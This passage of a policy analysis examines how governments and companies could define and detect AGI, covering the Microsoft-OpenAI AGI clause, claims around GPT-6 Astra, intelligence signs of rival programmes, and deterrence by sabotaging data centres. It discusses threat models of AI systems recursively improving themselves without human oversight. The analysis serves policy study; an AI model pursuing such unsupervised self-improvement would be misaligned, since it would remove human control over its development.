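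A ban needs a tighter definition than a study does, because a company has to know whether a model would be illegal before training it, and testing the finished model would be too late. The bill must also supply its own definition, because if a court applied the government's new official one, the ban would cover spam filters.

Governments have also attached procedures to terms other than AGI. A June 2026 presidential order set up a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, three bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), must develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA uses to decide whether a new model counts as a frontier model. A company can ask in advance whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* lists this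 classified testing alongside cyber defence measures.

In ordinary speech, "frontier model" is no clearer than "AGI", but here it comes with a test and an agency to apply it. Section 1535 provides neither for AGI. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train for, but also prevents a company or an ally from checking the result. Several bills pending in Congress also rely on evaluations of frontier AI.

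The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at "general-purpose" AI models rather than AGI, and imposes duties on their developers. These models must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which the large language models of 2023 could already do. Such a low threshold suits a law about paperwork and transparency, which should apply to many products, but it would be useless for singling out the one foreign system that justifies an emergency response.

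### Harrigan's wording as a trigger

Of these texts, Harrigan's amendment comes closest to something a ministry could use. Its main strength is that, unlike a wage-weighted definition or the ten-ability scale, it mostly lists abilities that could cause serious harm or speed up the development of other dangerous abilities.

This also makes the definition harder to evade, because a government that wanted to stay below the threshold would have to give up some of the abilities that make AI useful in war. It might still try to avoid the threshold by dividing the work among specialised systems, with one for network attacks and another for chemistry. The amendment uses the plural "systems", as OpenAI's charter does, but doesn't settle whether such a collection would count as AGI.

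Agreement would be harder because officials would have to fix the number of domains, choose the experts and define "model autonomy" in a testable way. The Pentagon's tiers would probably help its own staff agree, since they would all work from the same document. But the amendment describes the tiers as internal, so allies might never see them, and an allied government that had to join a response could be using a different standard.

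Outsiders could observe expert performance in a model if they were free to test it, although publishing tests of weapons knowledge is dangerous. For a rival's secret model, the amendment relies on a team of analysts with access to classified reports, who would have to produce an assessment at least once a year. Yearly assessments may be too infrequent, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose.

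The wording's other weakness is that it can trigger action too late, because it requires breadth. Suppose a rival's AI reaches expert level at cyberattack in January, at research in June, at persuasion in September and at chemistry the following March. A trigger that required any four of the six domains would take effect 14 months after the AI became expert at cyberattack, even if the ministry's main fear was an attack on its power grid.

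## Who declares that AGI has arrived

Even a well-worded trigger needs someone to decide when a system meets it. Harrigan's proposed amendment would leave this to analysts inside the Pentagon, but nobody has seen how they would do it. Microsoft and OpenAI have had more practice. From 2019 to 2026, they had agreements under which the arrival of AGI would change who could use OpenAI's technology and who had to pay whom. They changed the rules for recognising AGI at least twice before they stopped relying on AGI as a trigger.

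### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The contracts are mostly secret, but Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, used the companies' announcements and a press report to piece together how the clause changed.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power but didn't want to reorganise around selling a product. OpenAI planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The "pre-" mattered because Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

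This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because it would no longer have to share what it built, and gave Microsoft a reason to prefer a late declaration, which would give it more years of access to better technology. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, and the main phrases of that definition all have more than one sensible reading.

OpenAI also seems to have had the power to declare AGI by itself. When the companies created a panel in 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its declaration would "now be verified", which implies that nobody had to verify it before. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays off its investors and says goodbye, leaving them with "no legal recourse". OpenAI probably couldn't have used this power lightly, since it still depended on Microsoft for money and computers.

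A 2023 agreement reportedly took away much of OpenAI's power to declare AGI. The Information described the agreement in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would declare AGI after good test results. OpenAI still gained from reaching the figure early, but Microsoft had less reason to resist because by then it could expect everything it had been promised.

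The figure is less precise than it looks, because judging "ability" requires a forecast. Suppose a system makes $10 billion in profit in its first year. Someone who expects ten such years would say that it qualified immediately, but someone who expects rivals to halve its profits after two years and wipe them out after four would predict only $30 billion (10 + 10 + 5 + 5) and say that it didn't.

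Profit also depends on prices and competition, so OpenAI could have delayed reaching the profit threshold for AGI by charging its customers less. Like employment statistics, profit would not reveal a rival's secret model.

### The panel of October 2025

The October 2025 agreement kept OpenAI's right to declare AGI but required an "independent expert panel" to verify the declaration. It also reduced what depended on the panel's verdict. The table shows when each main term would end and which company would want it to end sooner.

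| Term | When it would end | Who would want this sooner |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | When the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that is earlier | OpenAI |
| Microsoft has exclusive rights, and its Azure cloud is the only one that offers developers access to OpenAI's models | At "AGI", with no further detail | OpenAI |
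| Compute thresholds apply to models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI | When AGI is declared | Microsoft |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI | Neither |

After this change, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights with an announcement, and Microsoft would keep access to models and products until 2032 even if the panel agreed that AGI had arrived. A verdict could still save OpenAI a lot of money. For example, if OpenAI had owed Microsoft a fifth of an annual revenue of $50 billion, a ruling one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion.

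The announced terms referred to three different events: a declaration, a verification, and simply "AGI". If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had verified it in September, Microsoft might have been freed from the compute thresholds six months before it lost its share of revenue, and the companies could have argued about when exclusivity ended. The full contract may have settled this. A ministry drafting its own order should name one event and use the same words for it throughout.

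The panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. This worked for the contract because OpenAI had reasons to make that declaration. A ministry watching a foreign laboratory that prefers to keep quiet could not rely on the same trigger.

The companies didn't announce who would choose the panel's members, what evidence they would see or how long they could take. They also didn't publish the definition the panel would apply, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the $100 billion figure still counted.

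### The clause ends

On 27 February 2026 the companies issued a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Each company therefore had the same reasons as in October to want an early or late verdict. The statement corrected no flaws in the contract's terms and was presumably meant to reassure people who wondered whether the deal still stood.

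Two months later, the companies replaced it with an agreement dated 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

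Under the current terms, neither company gains or loses if somebody declares AGI. Under the October terms, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft had no announced end date if the panel never verified AGI, while Microsoft could have lost those payments through a single verdict. The current terms limit both risks with an end date and a cap. Congress made a similar choice in section 1535, which ties the steering committee's duties to calendar dates.

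The clause's history is a warning to anyone who wants to make serious consequences depend on AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI had expert lawyers and knew the technology in detail, yet after seven years they chose fixed dates instead. They may have had other reasons for the April deal, which also ended Microsoft's exclusivity. The panel apparently never ruled on anything, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

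### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after the clause ended. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman thought future observers might date AGI's arrival to Astra, saying, "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

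Brockman added that he personally thought "we're there", but would "leave it up to the reader to decide" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Franzen wrote that OpenAI believed Astra probably marked the onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that the company wasn't officially calling it AGI and that Brockman had given only his own view. A foreign analyst might conclude from the first article that OpenAI had declared AGI, and from the second that it hadn't. If a ministry's order depends on a developer's declaration, the order must specify who can make one and in what form, such as a signed board resolution.

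Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly dismissed the term a few days earlier, telling a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". The quotations come second-hand from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI and based partly on a Guardian article, so an analyst should find the recording before relying on the exact words. Altman had made a similar remark in the summer of 2025, when he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025).

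### What a declaration is worth

OpenAI's leaders made bolder claims about AGI after the clause ended. In January 2025, when rumours spread online that the company had secretly built AGI, Altman told people to lower their expectations and wrote, "nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 he was saying "We are now in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence*, 2026). A week later, the company's chief futurist explained why he thought society might already have entered an AGI era (Achiam and Jaffee, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, 2026).

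OpenAI may have spoken more freely because money no longer depended on the word, but its models had also improved enormously in those 18 months, which could explain the change just as well. One exception to the pattern is an interview some time after the October 2025 agreement, in which Altman suggested that AGI might already have passed without anyone noticing, according to Windows Central. He also said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a definition.

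Brockman's remark is weak evidence, whatever his motives, because OpenAI risked little by making it. The calculation used earlier for a laboratory that stops publishing shows why. Suppose a ministry starts with a 10% chance that a company has reached AGI, and that companies claim AGI in 90% of the cases where they have it and 60% of the cases where they don't. A claim raises the estimate only to about 14%, or 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54). If claiming AGI had serious drawbacks for a company, companies might do it in 60% of true cases and 5% of false ones, and a claim would raise the estimate to 57%.

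Siegler thinks Brockman used AGI as a marketing term because it had no downside. He argues that the more important news was the significant role earlier models played in supervising Astra's training, because AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress. A ministry could act on that news without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

Others rejected the claim. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported Australian specialists' doubts.

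### What governments did at the launch

The official procedures that applied to Astra didn't depend on whether it was AGI. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. Constantin points out that this review was voluntary, and that the framework behind it expressly doesn't give advance approval. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only after it is on the market, and the Act's threshold is well below AGI.

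Neither procedure therefore produced an official finding about Brockman's claim. A ministry might have changed a secret plan because of the claim without outsiders knowing. The release changed because of Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which led OpenAI to add safety tests and restrict the model's strongest abilities.

### Astra by each family of definition

A government checking the claim in September 2026 could have started with published results. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of scores, but few compare the model with people.

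| Family | Published results | Missing from the launch results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 20.8% of freelance projects in Anthropic's comparison; 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work | A GDPval score; physical work | Not AGI on the freelance projects; unproven for office work |
| Google DeepMind's levels | 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath | Comparison with skilled adults over a wide range of tasks | At least Emerging; too little evidence for Competent |
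| Breadth | Very high scores in mathematics, abstract puzzles and recall from long texts | Hearing, reaction speed, long-term memory and a total score | Probably not AGI |
| Parity with a person | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software | Open-ended or physical tasks | Parity at learning unfamiliar games, with OpenAI's set-up |

The freelance projects may understate Astra's ability, but its results on other work were mixed. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than the model it replaced on a set of economically weighted tasks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The difference was about 80 points on the Elo rating scale, which means the older model would be expected to win about 61% of comparisons.

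The levels are hard to apply to Astra because they require a human comparison group. Its score of 97.6% in very hard mathematics must exceed that of nearly every adult, but the page reporting that score has no sample of accountants, engineers or nurses who attempted Astra's other tasks. A percentile can't be calculated from scores that only compare one model with another.

Whether Astra counts as AGI under a definition based on breadth of ability depends mostly on memory. Astra scored 95.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 100% on one test of recall from long texts. OpenAI also gave it a way to keep notes and search its earlier work during long programming jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count those notes as memory, so Astra could still score zero for storing long-term memories and fail to qualify as AGI on their scale.

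Astra's best case is on parity with humans. ARC Prize found that, with OpenAI's software, Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person, and concluded that it had surpassed human parity on this measure. If that were enough for AGI, though, OpenAI might not have been first. In August, the chip company Nvidia had reported that its own software, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, cleared every level of the public games. Without that software, Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Astra's 99.9% came from a different set of games, but it still isn't obvious whether Nvidia, Anthropic or neither should have announced that AGI had arrived.

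None of the four families supports a confident finding that general intelligence as a whole has been achieved, and two lack the data to rule it out firmly. A panel that had to decide on 3 September would have needed to run many of the tests itself.

It would also have needed its own records. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five scores had changed after publication. Astra's rate of invented answers changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. An order triggered by a rate below 3% would have taken effect that afternoon and then stopped applying, even though the model had not changed.

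Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats tests under different conditions until its score improves. They also noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many questions were in its test for invented answers. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel thinks the changes to OpenAI's scores have a more innocent explanation, since software and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. Not all the changes favoured OpenAI. Chen suggests that companies should explain any revision of a published score, and a government panel could require that explanation before accepting the score.

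### What a government panel would need

The panel would need access to unreleased models, because AGI may exist inside a company long before the public can use it. The October agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI let Microsoft use research methods until the panel's verdict, including models meant only for research or internal use. Altman was due to show OpenAI's newest model to the Trump administration in late July 2026, more than a month before Astra's release, but a demonstration lets the company choose the tasks.

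Panel members should choose the tasks themselves and control the surrounding software and the budget. ARC Prize tested Astra at several settings for how much it reasons before acting. Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest setting with OpenAI's software, but only 62.7% at the highest setting with the standard software. OpenAI's software works partly by preserving reasoning that the testers can't see. A panel would want the legal power to inspect that reasoning, or at least to question the engineers who can.

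The definition must stay the same once the panel starts work. OpenAI's descriptions of AGI have ranged from outperforming people at most paid work to a "spiritual concept". A panel that had to choose among them would be making policy, because the choice would largely decide whether AGI had arrived. The minister should choose the definition and publish it unless secrecy is essential. Panel members could recommend changes for the next case, but not for the current one.

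Members also need to have no stake in the result, because even a minority with a stake can make false alarms much more likely. Suppose a panel of five decides by majority, and each member has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking that AGI has arrived. If their errors are independent, the panel raises a false alarm about 6% of the time. If two members always vote "yes" because they would profit from it, the panel raises a false alarm whenever at least one of the other three is wrong, which happens 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

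Real members would see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so even an honest panel would do worse than 6%.

Qualified people without a stake are hard to find, because many AI experts own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them. Officials have interests too. An intelligence service that reports a rival's AGI may get a larger budget, while a finance ministry that would have to pay for the response may keep asking for more evidence. The country's own AI companies might win contracts if the government believed a rival had AGI, but they would have a reason to deny it if the response also put soldiers around their laboratories. All of these people could give evidence, but they shouldn't vote on whether AGI has arrived.

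Finally, the panel needs a deadline. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3 for a Google model on 13 October, 40 days after Astra's launch, and 97.72% for an Anthropic model on 9 November. A panel that spent three months on Astra would have reported in early December, by which time three companies had models with similar scores. Even 30 days might be too long for a decision about securing model weights.

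The order must also specify what happens if the panel reaches no verdict in time. Under the October agreement, Microsoft's access to research methods would end after 2030 even if the panel never ruled. A ministry could similarly have cheap or reversible actions, such as extra intelligence collection, start automatically when the deadline passes, but sabotage should not start this way.

### How far the commercial case applies to a state

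The lesson about incentives is the easiest to apply to governments. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and the remedy was to have someone else check the declaration. A ministry should be just as reluctant to let an agency make a finding that would expand the agency's powers. Officials who can't agree on how to define machine intelligence may also settle for a number like the $100 billion figure, which is easy to measure but has little to do with the danger.

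Other parts of the case depend on Microsoft and OpenAI being partners. They could renegotiate a clause that stopped suiting them, and go to court if that failed. Two rival states can do neither unless they sign a treaty. Microsoft also had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so a panel could have examined the system in dispute. A ministry's panel could demand the same access from companies in its own country, but for a foreign laboratory it would have only public results and whatever spies could collect.

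OpenAI would have gained money by announcing AGI, but a rival government that announced it might invite sabotage. That government could prefer to stay silent, or to claim AGI falsely to frighten its neighbours. Companies will also stop using the word if a domestic law imposes heavy duties on any company that declares AGI, so such a law should let the panel open a case without a declaration.

The fixed dates the companies finally settled on work for only some of a ministry's decisions. A ministry can schedule network security work and annual reviews without mentioning AGI, but it can't sensibly schedule an attack on a foreign laboratory for 2030 regardless of what the laboratory has built. Somebody would still have to judge a particular system, and a wrong judgement would be much harder to correct than a mistaken payment between two companies.

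## Recognising AGI in a rival country's programme

If a ministry's order takes effect "when a rival achieves AGI", its intelligence service will have to rely on clues from outside the rival's laboratories. Most of the clues that are easy to collect show only what a laboratory has the means to build.

### Signs visible from outside

Large data centres are the easiest sign to find, because they use a lot of electricity and have distinctive cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that satellites can still find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. By its figures, such a site draws about 10 megawatts.

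Smaller sites are much harder to find because there are so many candidates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough to power about 100 H100s.

Public records reveal a lot about AI computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The Washington Times (2025) described an unclassified report that gave the addresses, operational status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres.

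Electricity use is a less dependable sign. A state could power a hidden site off the grid with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which generate up to a few hundred megawatts. A trigger set in megawatts would also soon be out of date, because each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. Computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 4 MW in two years (10 / 1.6²).

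Even an accurate count of chips is a poor guide to capability. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) uses public figures to compare the largest American and Chinese training runs of 2025. xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Yet in January 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a widely used index of benchmarks, at a quarter of the price. An analyst who knew only each country's computing power would have expected a much wider gap.

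In June 2026 DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). Hiring plans and public statements show what a company wants to do, but American companies have announced the same goal for years. Because DeepSeek is a private firm, an order that refers to "a rival" should specify whether a company's success counts, or only a system that the government can use.

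Published models are the best evidence available from outside. Most Chinese laboratories release their model weights, so the ministry can run the models on its own computers, with its own software and tests. The results show the least that a laboratory can do, but it may have a better model that it hasn't released.

### Signs that stay hidden

The most direct evidence of AGI would be inside the laboratory, in unreleased models and the results of internal tests. New algorithms are even harder to detect, because a method that makes training ten times as efficient has much the same effect as ten times as many chips but needs no new building. An intelligence service would probably need an informant, a leak or intercepted messages to learn about any of these.

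How a laboratory uses a finished model is also hard to observe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that it is much easier for inspectors to check for new training than to check that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research. In satellite images, a data centre running models that do AI research looks like one running models that answer customers' questions. The commentary treated the limits of the models of August 2025 as some reassurance, since they didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much. That reassurance is weaker now that OpenAI has used earlier models to help supervise Astra's training.

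| Sign | How outsiders could learn of it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Satellite images, permits, suppliers' records | How much AI a country could train or run | What the chips are doing |
| Electricity use | Grid data, infrared images | The rough size of a site | Whether the site is for AI at all |
| Hiring and stated aims | Job advertisements, interviews | Ambition and funding | Whether the work is succeeding |
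| Published models | Downloading and testing them | The least a laboratory can do | Whether it has something better |
| Internal test results | Informants, leaks | Performance on those tests | Whether the tests were good and the reports honest |
| Unreleased models | Stolen weights, informants | Actual capability, if analysts can run the model | How the rival will use it |
| New algorithms | Informants, intercepted messages | Likely future gains from the same chips | How large the gains will be, and when |

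A ministry that tracked only large language models could also miss AGI developed another way. In a study of AI in Wuhan, Hannas, Chang and Chou report that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring an approach to AGI in which AI learns by interacting with real surroundings. If that approach worked, scores for published language models might not reveal it.

### One Chinese term, several translations

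China's official documents can leave unclear whether it intends to build AGI. Many of them mention *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence". GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. The first suggests an attempt to match the human mind, while the last could describe a chatbot that is also used in a factory.

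Specialists disagree about what the Chinese term for general AI usually means, even within Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a translator's note, CSET says it chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thinking. But William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, told The Diplomat that their team had read thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. Chinese authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. According to Hannas and Chang, the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept that Goertzel called AGI.

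The brackets are good evidence that many Chinese authors are thinking of the English term, but they don't show what those authors mean by it, because English speakers don't agree on its meaning. A ministry should therefore keep the Chinese term in its translations and judge each document by the work it requires. A budget for putting AI into factories is very different evidence from a budget for automating AI research, even if both documents use the same term.

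The uncertainty has let American analysts draw opposite conclusions from the same policy. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI+" plan for using AI across the economy. China Brief (2025) described the plan as part of a pursuit of AGI that dates back to a 2017 national strategy, and wrote that Beijing sees AGI as a source of international power. Luong says the plan makes widespread adoption the central principle of Chinese AI policy. AEI, a Washington think tank, likewise holds that China is trying to spread AI through its economy quickly, not competing for AGI breakthroughs.

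CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four interpretations of China's policy and concludes that the reality is a "messy" mixture of them. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI research as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. This is probably the safest reading, but it is too vague to trigger defence or intelligence action.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

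In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, without settling what China was doing. The proposal was at the top of the list of recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for. The Commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies the project would need.

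The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two halves set different thresholds, because a system that equalled the best physicists, programmers and lawyers without beating them would meet only the first. Congress could have funded the project for years without knowing which system would count as completing it.

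One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but critics found no evidence of such a race in the commission's full report. The report ran to nearly 800 pages and mentioned AGI only when recommending that the United States build it. Critics also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a different justification in an interview with Axios (2025). He thought the United States should assume that China's progress might surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This is a reasonable planning assumption, given how much outsiders can't see. It supports better security and more intelligence collection, but it is a weaker argument for a race, because a public American race could persuade China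 to start the programme that the Commission feared.

Luong, a policy analyst at the Commission, later described China differently. In March 2026 she repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but distinguished it from China's "general AI", which she associated with goals such as higher factory output. She left open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because American export controls limit its supply of chips. If the controls are the reason, China's priorities could change once it has enough chips.

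### Sabotage as a deterrent

A race would also give each country a motive to attack the other's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage should decide that a bid for dominance isn't worth attempting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because they think it would provoke attacks that it would then have to withstand.

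The proposed attacks would escalate in steps, each giving the rival a chance to stop. A state would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The condition for starting up the ladder is much less clear. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't define precisely which AI projects are destabilising. Hendrycks later suggested a "recursion" as an example, meaning thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI doubts that this would work as a red line, for three reasons:

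- It comes very late. If the AIs improve quickly, the other state may have no time to notice and respond.
- Laboratories automate research gradually, so no particular week marks the crossing.
- Foreigners can't easily see it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something that it needs the inspections to detect.

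Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it would be hard to establish who carried out an attack. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", but no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to clarify their limits through continuing talks, and through small attacks if talks fail. They also think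 recursive self-improvement by AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

The best-known advocates of sabotage as a deterrent do not extend this defence to AGI. They call AGI a "vacuous" threshold and agree that threatening sabotage over it wouldn't tell a rival what to avoid. They therefore reject the sentence in the ministry's order.

Their comparison with the power grid answers only part of MIRI's objection. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. A recursion would take place inside a data centre, so the state making the threat might not know it had begun. Ambiguity can make a rival more cautious, but it doesn't help an analyst find out what the rival is doing.

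A government can keep its public warning vague, so that the rival is unsure what would trigger action, while giving its own officials a precise order. If the order is vague too, the officials who must carry it out will also have to guess.

### Red lines and verification in 2026

Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One participant called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters saw what the paper calls a "specification problem". The more exactly someone defines a red line, for instance as a benchmark score, the further it moves from the danger it is supposed to represent.

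MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily, but a line there would also stop a great deal of harmless work. Rivals would probably accept it only as part of an agreement with inspections, and the technology for that isn't ready. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists technical problems that researchers would have to solve before countries could prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden data centres or training spread across many small ones.

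Governments may also be less willing to attack than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and would hesitate to go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. That makes them less likely to attack by mistake but more likely to miss a real threat.

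Sarah Kreps argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the most dangerous time may be the long period before AGI, when states know little about each other's progress. Karl Mueller shares Mitre's worry that states may attack because of what they believe about a rival's AI, even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power.

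CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may be neither "discrete nor observable", but still wants the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier models. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has said agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on data centres. This is sensible because it would make officials state their standard of evidence before a crisis.

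### Proposals for regular reports on China

Some of this tracking could become legally required. With Honor Action (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan defence legislation, asked senators in March 2026 to add AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. The Pentagon would have to identify the Chinese organisations, researchers, data centres and energy projects most relevant to AGI. It would also assess ways to spot large increases in electricity use that might indicate AGI development, and describe Chinese efforts to obtain chips, model weights and research findings from abroad.

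The proposed text also requires an assessment of how well each detection method works and where it fails. This may be its most useful part, since readers could then judge how much confidence a finding deserves. The report would also cover ways to disrupt Chinese projects.

A system would count as AGI if it performed at or above human level in "most cognitive tasks of economic value", or if the Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence, designated it as AGI because it might substantially alter the strategic balance between the two countries. The first criterion has the same problems as the definition in OpenAI's charter. The second directly addresses the strategic danger, but outsiders could not check whether a system met it. A Secretary could designate a narrow code-breaking system, or any other system that he or she wanted Congress to treat as a threat.

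The same letter includes a second proposal, with much the same text as Harrigan's amendment, which defines AGI by expert performance. If Congress passed both, one part of the Pentagon could report that China had AGI while another, using the other definition, reported that it didn't. Neither has force unless Congress enacts it. Both would require only reports and preparations, so a mistaken finding would do limited damage unless another order relied on it.

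### How a false alarm could happen

Suppose a rival's government publishes a plan to achieve breakthroughs in *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which a translator renders as "AGI". In the same month, satellites photograph a new 200 MW data centre, and the country's best-known AI company announces that it will double its staff. An analyst counts these as three signs of AGI. If they were independent and as reliable as the invented signs used earlier, they would raise the chance of AGI from 10% to 88%.

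All three signs come from one government programme to put AI into factories. The plan announced the programme, the data centre will run the AI and the company hired people to sell it. They count as one sign, so the correct figure is 31%.

The ministry is considering a cyberattack on the data centre. The attack would prevent 100 units of loss if the rival had AGI and cause 300 if it didn't, mainly through retaliation. If the probability that the rival has AGI is 88%, the attack has an expected gain of about 51 units. At 31%, it has an expected loss of about 177. The rival would probably also move its research to better-hidden sites, leaving the ministry with fewer signs to watch.

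Under normal procedure, another department might catch the mistake by questioning the translation or asking what the data centre was for. But officials who believe that AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first may not wait for these checks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who held that view recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes.

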